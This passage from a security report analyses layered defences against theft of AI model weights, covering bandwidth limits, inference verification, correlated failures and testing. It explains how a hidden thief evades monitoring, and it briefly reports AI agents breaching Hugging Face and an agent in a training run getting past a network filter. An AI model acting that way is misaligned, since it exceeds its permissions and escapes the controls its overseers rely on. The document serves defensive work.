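| Encrypted drive carried out of the building | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Encrypted backup already outside, plus its key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Forgotten, unencrypted checkpoint on an office server | No | No | No | No |

This developer has four layers, but only the bulk copy has to pass all of them. Key control is the backup's only protection, so bypassing it leaves the backup exposed, while the bulk copy still has to pass the other three layers. No layer protects the checkpoint, so finding and deleting it would help more than adding a fifth layer to the main network.

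### A worked example

Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB) and the network could carry 1,000 GB out per day, but the developer limits it to 10 GB per day. The developer also recomputes a sample of replies to verify them, which leaves a hidden thief only 0.5 percent of the traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that share for its largest model.

With both layers, the theft takes 1,000 / (10 × 0.005), or 20,000 days.

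| Layers working | Thief can send per day | Full file | Copy at a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit and verification | 0.05 GB | 20,000 days | 2,000 days |
| Limit only | 10 GB | 100 days | 10 days |
| Verification only | 5 GB | 200 days | 20 days |
| Neither | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 2.4 hours |

The bandwidth limit alone makes the theft 100 times slower, and verification alone makes it 200 times slower. Together they make it 20,000 times slower because the thief has to hide data within traffic that is already scarce. The slowdowns multiply only if bypassing one layer leaves the other working.

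Neither layer helps if a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights. The thief then needs only a 32-byte key, which takes under a second to send even with both layers working. Revoking the key does not help once the thief has it.

The 20,000 days apply to a thief who stays hidden. A thief who doesn't mind setting off alarms could fill the whole 10 GB with weights and finish in 100 days, but the verification server would probably raise an alert on the first day.

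A service that sends its customers 1,000 GB of text a day could not use a 10 GB limit, so it would start from the third row, with only one layer of defence.

### The time left and the time to respond

To judge these delays, the developer has to compare them with the time it needs to detect and stop a thief. Kutscher reports median detection times of 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Stopping the intruder then takes additional time. Microsoft, for example, first blocked the stolen key 11 days after the State Department's report.

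The next table combines these figures. It assumes the same chance of detection every day and 11 days between detection and containment.

| Layers working | What the thief takes | Time needed | Thief succeeds if median detection is 14 days | Thief succeeds if it is 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit only | Full file | 100 days | 1% | 60% |
| Verification only | Full file | 200 days | Under 0.1% | 34% |
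| Limit only | Tenth-size copy | 10 days | 100% | 100% |
| Verification only | Tenth-size copy | 20 days | 64% | 95% |
| Both | Tenth-size copy | 2,000 days | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If either layer is bypassed, this developer would probably still stop an ordinary intruder who wants the full file. Neither layer alone gives much protection against a patient spy who will settle for a compressed copy. The developer needs to shorten both the 11 days and the time to detection, for instance by letting the night shift disconnect a server without asking an executive.

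The "limit only" rows are probably too optimistic. Verification also raises alerts, so losing it delays detection as well as speeding up the theft. When removing a layer from the calculation, the developer should change both the speed of the theft and the time to detection.

### The chance that several layers fail

The chance that layers A, B and C all fail follows from the chain rule of probability:

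P(A, B and C fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has) × P(C fails, given that A and B have)

Three independent layers that each fail 10 percent of the time fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time.

Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that a single event, such as the theft of an administrator's password, disables all three layers. The chance of all three failing rises from 0.1 percent to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent. That is about 51 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

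Testing each layer separately would not reveal that their failures are correlated. Each layer would fail 14.5 percent of the time, and multiplying the three rates would suggest a joint failure rate of 0.3 percent. But once the first layer has failed, the chance that the second has failed too rises from 14.5 to 41 percent. If both have failed, the chance that the third has also failed is 86 percent.

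Adding a fourth layer that fails 10 percent of the time would lower the total chance of failure only from 5.1 to 5.0 percent if the same password controls it. Reducing the chance of the shared event from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the total to 1.1 percent. RAND's four layers for SL4 and eight for SL5 therefore protect much less if the developer has not first put them under separate control.

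### What layers are likely to share

Administrator accounts are the most obvious shared cause of failure. In the worked example, an administrator who can change both the limit and the verification rules can reduce 20,000 days to one. The developer should give each layer its own administrators and prevent them from granting themselves access to another layer.

An intruder may also find the passwords it needs along the way. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the system used a malicious dataset to run code on one processing machine, collected credentials there and moved into other internal clusters. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

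The attack took place over one weekend. Hugging Face discovered it because software, with help from an AI model, connected several signals in its logs. If each cluster had kept separate logs that nobody compared, the signals might have looked like everyday noise.

Layers with different administrators can still be bypassed together if they share an identity system, which verifies who is logging in. If one system authenticates the person who raises the bandwidth limit, both people who approve a transfer and the person who requests a key, someone who can forge its logins can impersonate them all. Attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins in this way.

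Suppliers are another shared dependency. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, was breached twice in October 2026. In the first breach, intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customers' accounts and sometimes reached datasets and partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

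*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the second breach came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October and used it to reach those machines the next day. Even if Fireworks had replaced all its own passwords after the first breach, this route would have stayed open.

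Hardware suppliers create the same problem. A developer can buy encryption devices from two manufacturers, as the SL5 draft requires, but it has few AI chip makers to choose from if it wants different processors in its inference and verification servers.

If several layers send their alerts to the same logging system, a thief can stop all the alerts by disabling that system. The thief then does not have to defeat the layers themselves, because nobody will respond to what they detect. Because of a single setting, Anthropic lost both its filters and the record of what they would have flagged. The developer can store a second copy of the logs elsewhere and raise an alarm when a layer sends nothing.

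Otherwise independent layers can fail together if they share configuration. For example, the bandwidth limit, the traffic classifier and the approval system might all read the same list of trusted machines. If an engineer adds a new storage server to that list to fix an urgent fault, this one reasonable-looking edit opens a route through all three layers. Separate lists would take more work to maintain, but a mistake in one would not affect the others.

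### Programs that failed together

Using different technologies or different teams does not guarantee independent failures either. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test. It examined a way to make software more reliable: several people write the same program separately, all the versions are run, and the majority's answer is accepted. This works best if the versions' errors are unrelated.

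Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor in a simplified missile-defence system. They were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested version.

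The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed less than 1 percent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed in all of those cases. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3. The programmers lived on opposite sides of the country, so copying is unlikely to explain the overlap.

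Different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the corner point in the middle. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in at least two programs.

Critics blamed the students' methods and said a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the critics' own experiments had never tested whether failures were independent. It cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 cases, which used a method close to the one the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent.

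Redundancy still helped. The average program failed about 700 times in a million, while groups of three failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed about once in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded that the usual calculation exaggerated the value of extra versions, not that extra versions were useless.

The experiment covered one small program and accidental mistakes, so its numbers do not carry over to weight security, but the underlying problem probably does. A team writing an output filter and another writing a network gateway may both forget the same unusual file format, and a thief would look for that kind of gap.

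Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, and that people have started to experiment with N-version programming again. If the same model writes every version, though, the versions may have even more in common than the students' programs did. A developer that wants two different gateways should test them for shared failures, whether people or models wrote the code.

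### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Shared difficulty can be measured. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply earlier research on software reliability to security, using two intrusion detectors as their example. The chance that both miss the next attack is

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the shares of attacks that detectors A and B miss on average. The covariance is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, negative if each tends to catch the attacks the other misses, and zero if their failures are independent.

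Suppose 90 percent of attacks are crude and 10 percent are skilled. The two detectors do not influence each other, but both are worse at detecting skilled attacks.

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Skilled | 10% | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| Average | | 10% | 10% | 3.25% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1 percent, but the true figure is 3.25 percent. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the covariance, which arises when some attacks are harder than others for both detectors, even if nobody steals a password.

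Even 3.25 percent is too low an estimate of the chance that a thief who can choose the attack will get past both detectors. A thief who can carry out the skilled attack will always use it, and it gets past both 30 percent of the time. Because attackers choose which attacks to use, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack.

A well-informed thief will choose the weakest route to the weights, so the average chance of success across all routes can understate the risk. Suppose a thief has a 0.1 percent chance of success on each of nine routes and a 50 percent chance on a tenth. The average is about 5 percent, which might look acceptable, but a thief who knows about the tenth route will use it and succeed half the time. Improving the other nine would lower the average but leave that thief's chance of success at 50 percent.

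An outsider who does not know which route is weakest may try another first and set off an alarm, which is one reason to use decoys. But an insider is likely to know, so the developer should judge its defence by the weakest route it can find.

Littlewood and Strigini's most useful suggestion is "tailored diversity", which means making each layer strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others, rather than just choosing layers that differ. A bandwidth limit and strict key control form such a pair. The limit cannot stop a thief from copying out a small key. But a thief who cannot get the key has to move the weights in readable form from a working server, and the limit slows that down.

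A second filter that also looks for improbable text adds less than its separate test results suggest, because a thief who writes natural prose can evade both. Without further testing, it is safe to assume only that two layers together fail no more often against a given type of attack than the better one does alone.

No developer has the numbers the formula requires, because there have been too few attacks by states to estimate how often a particular layer would miss one. Littlewood and Strigini accept that most of the inputs would be informed guesses, but argue that the calculation is still useful for comparing designs and for showing which guess matters most. That seems right, provided that nobody presents the 3.25 percent as a measurement.

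### When another layer reduces security

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can make a system less secure. His article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It identified three ways the extra guards could backfire.

Adding redundancy can make a system less safe in three ways. The first is a common-mode error, Sagan's term for a common-cause failure. A second engine lets an aircraft keep flying if the first stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. Similarly, each new guard could be working for terrorists. The second is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect somebody else to act. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer.

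Adding safeguards could also create new weaknesses for a company that protects model weights. A verification server adds another copy of the weights to steal. If two people must approve a transfer, each may rely on the other to read the request. A company that trusts its verification system may relax its bandwidth limit.

In the worked example, raising the limit from 10 to 100 GB a day would cut the time a thief needs to copy the full file from 100 days to ten if verification failed. The change looks safe only if verification is assumed to work, because the thief would then still need 2,000 days.

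Sagan's critics questioned the size of these effects, not their existence. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that Sagan's result depended on his assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each guard added lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards have no effect.

If each addition instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its previous level, the group becomes much more effective than Sagan's group ever does and never collapses. With a 5 percent reduction, it soon approaches complete effectiveness. No public data showed which curve was right.

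Bunn also noted that a larger guard force makes possible some safeguards that a small one may be unable to maintain, such as keeping two people present at every sensitive task. One traitor among 20 guards is also less dangerous than one among five. For model weights, this second point holds only if the traitor cannot act alone, because a single person with full access could take the whole file.

In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought that redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start by assessing the risks. This is a fair objection to treating guards as interchangeable parts, but it applies less to software layers that are meant to back one another up.

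Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation in *How a System Backfires* partly supported Sagan. In the model, hiring guards improved security at first, but infiltrators then reduced it again. Shirking made this decline worse. Overcompensation made the site more vulnerable to an infiltrator but did not cause a decline by itself.

The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but doesn't test them. It also keeps the capacity to supervise guards fixed while their number grows, which makes a decline more likely. A developer can avoid the equivalent mistake by identifying the new administrators, software and copies of the weights that a layer requires before adding it, and including them in the list of routes.

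### Silent failures

A layer that fails visibly may be out of action for an hour, but one that fails silently stays broken until somebody checks. If a layer breaks once a year and staff notice within a day, it is down 0.3 percent of the time. If they take three months to notice, it is down 25 percent of the time.

If two such layers failed independently, both would be down at once about 6 percent of the time, or less than 0.001 percent if staff noticed each failure within a day. Regular checks can therefore improve protection more than a better product would.

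Security failures can go undetected for months. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole customers' prompts from three companies that run AI models. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to such companies, responded by removing 125 connections from its list of services eligible for its "zero data retention" label. The label is meant to mark services that do not keep prompts, but it did not protect prompts from attackers who were already collecting them.

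Even an intermittent failure can make a theft much faster. Suppose verification in the worked example is down one day in ten and the thief can tell when. The thief sends 10 GB on those days and 0.05 GB on the others, an average of about 1.05 GB a day. The theft then takes about 960 days instead of 20,000.

An AI system could also steal the weights. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an AI agent in one of its training runs had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

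### Failing open or closed

Designers also have to decide what happens when a layer stops working. If the verification server crashes, the developer can keep sending replies without checking them, which is called failing open, or stop sending them, which is called failing closed. Failing open keeps the service running for customers but gives a thief a reason to crash the server.

Safety engineers often design systems to fail closed. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the programs disagree. Stopping the trains is inconvenient but safe. In the Airbus A310, a persistent disagreement between two programs disconnects the system that controls the wing flaps and slats, and the crew continue with backup procedures.

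An AI service has no perfect way to fail safely when a layer of defence develops a fault. A developer that stops all replies after every minor fault will lose customers, and staff will be under pressure to turn the layer off. Microsoft, for example, abandoned key rotation after an outage.

One compromise is to tighten the bandwidth limit when verification fails. In the worked example, cutting the limit from 10 GB to 1 GB a day would increase the time needed to transfer the full file from 100 days to 1,000. Staff could continue the most important work while they repaired the verification server.

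Software should be able to lower the bandwidth limit automatically, but raising it should require two people. Otherwise, a thief who took over the verification server could get the limit raised by sending false reports.

Whether to fail open or closed also depends on the layer. A cable that physically cannot carry data faster than the limit cannot fail open, which is a good reason to put the limit in hardware. A key service should fail closed, because servers that have already loaded the model can keep running while the service is down. If the logging system fails, the developer could let existing work continue but refuse new transfers and key requests until logging resumes.

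### Testing with a layer switched off

The calculations assume that the remaining layers work as planned. To test this, the developer can put a dummy file of random data, the same size as the weights, on a copy of the real system. Testers then disable one layer and try to get the file out by each route in the table. They record how much data leaves, how long it takes anyone to notice and how long it takes to stop the transfer.

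The testers can test for slow thefts without waiting 100 days by sending data at the thief's rate for a week and seeing whether an alert appears. If none does, they can increase the rate until somebody notices, which shows how fast a careful thief could send data unseen.

Nuclear sites run similar exercises. Bunn describes mock attacks in which both sides carry harmless weapons like those in laser tag. He considers them very valuable, even though the guards know when a test is happening and may be more alert than usual. An AI developer can reduce this problem by telling only a few managers about a test, who can stop the response before it disrupts customers. Bunn also recommends that people independent of the guard force design the tests, because guards are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking.

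Testing can reveal a shared weakness more easily than it can rule one out. If the remaining layers stop all 29 test attempts, the developer can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than one attempt in ten. Showing that they miss fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tests without a miss, and the tests would have to resemble a real thief's attacks.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can establish that separate programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft and similar systems need. A claim that eight layers protect a model against the most capable states will face the same difficulty.

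The developer should therefore also test the systems and accounts that layers share. Testers can take over a single administrator's account, shut down the logging system or feed a false login to the identity system, then count how many layers still work. If one account can both raise the bandwidth limit and turn off verification, the developer in the worked example has one day to respond, or 2.4 hours if the thief compresses the file.
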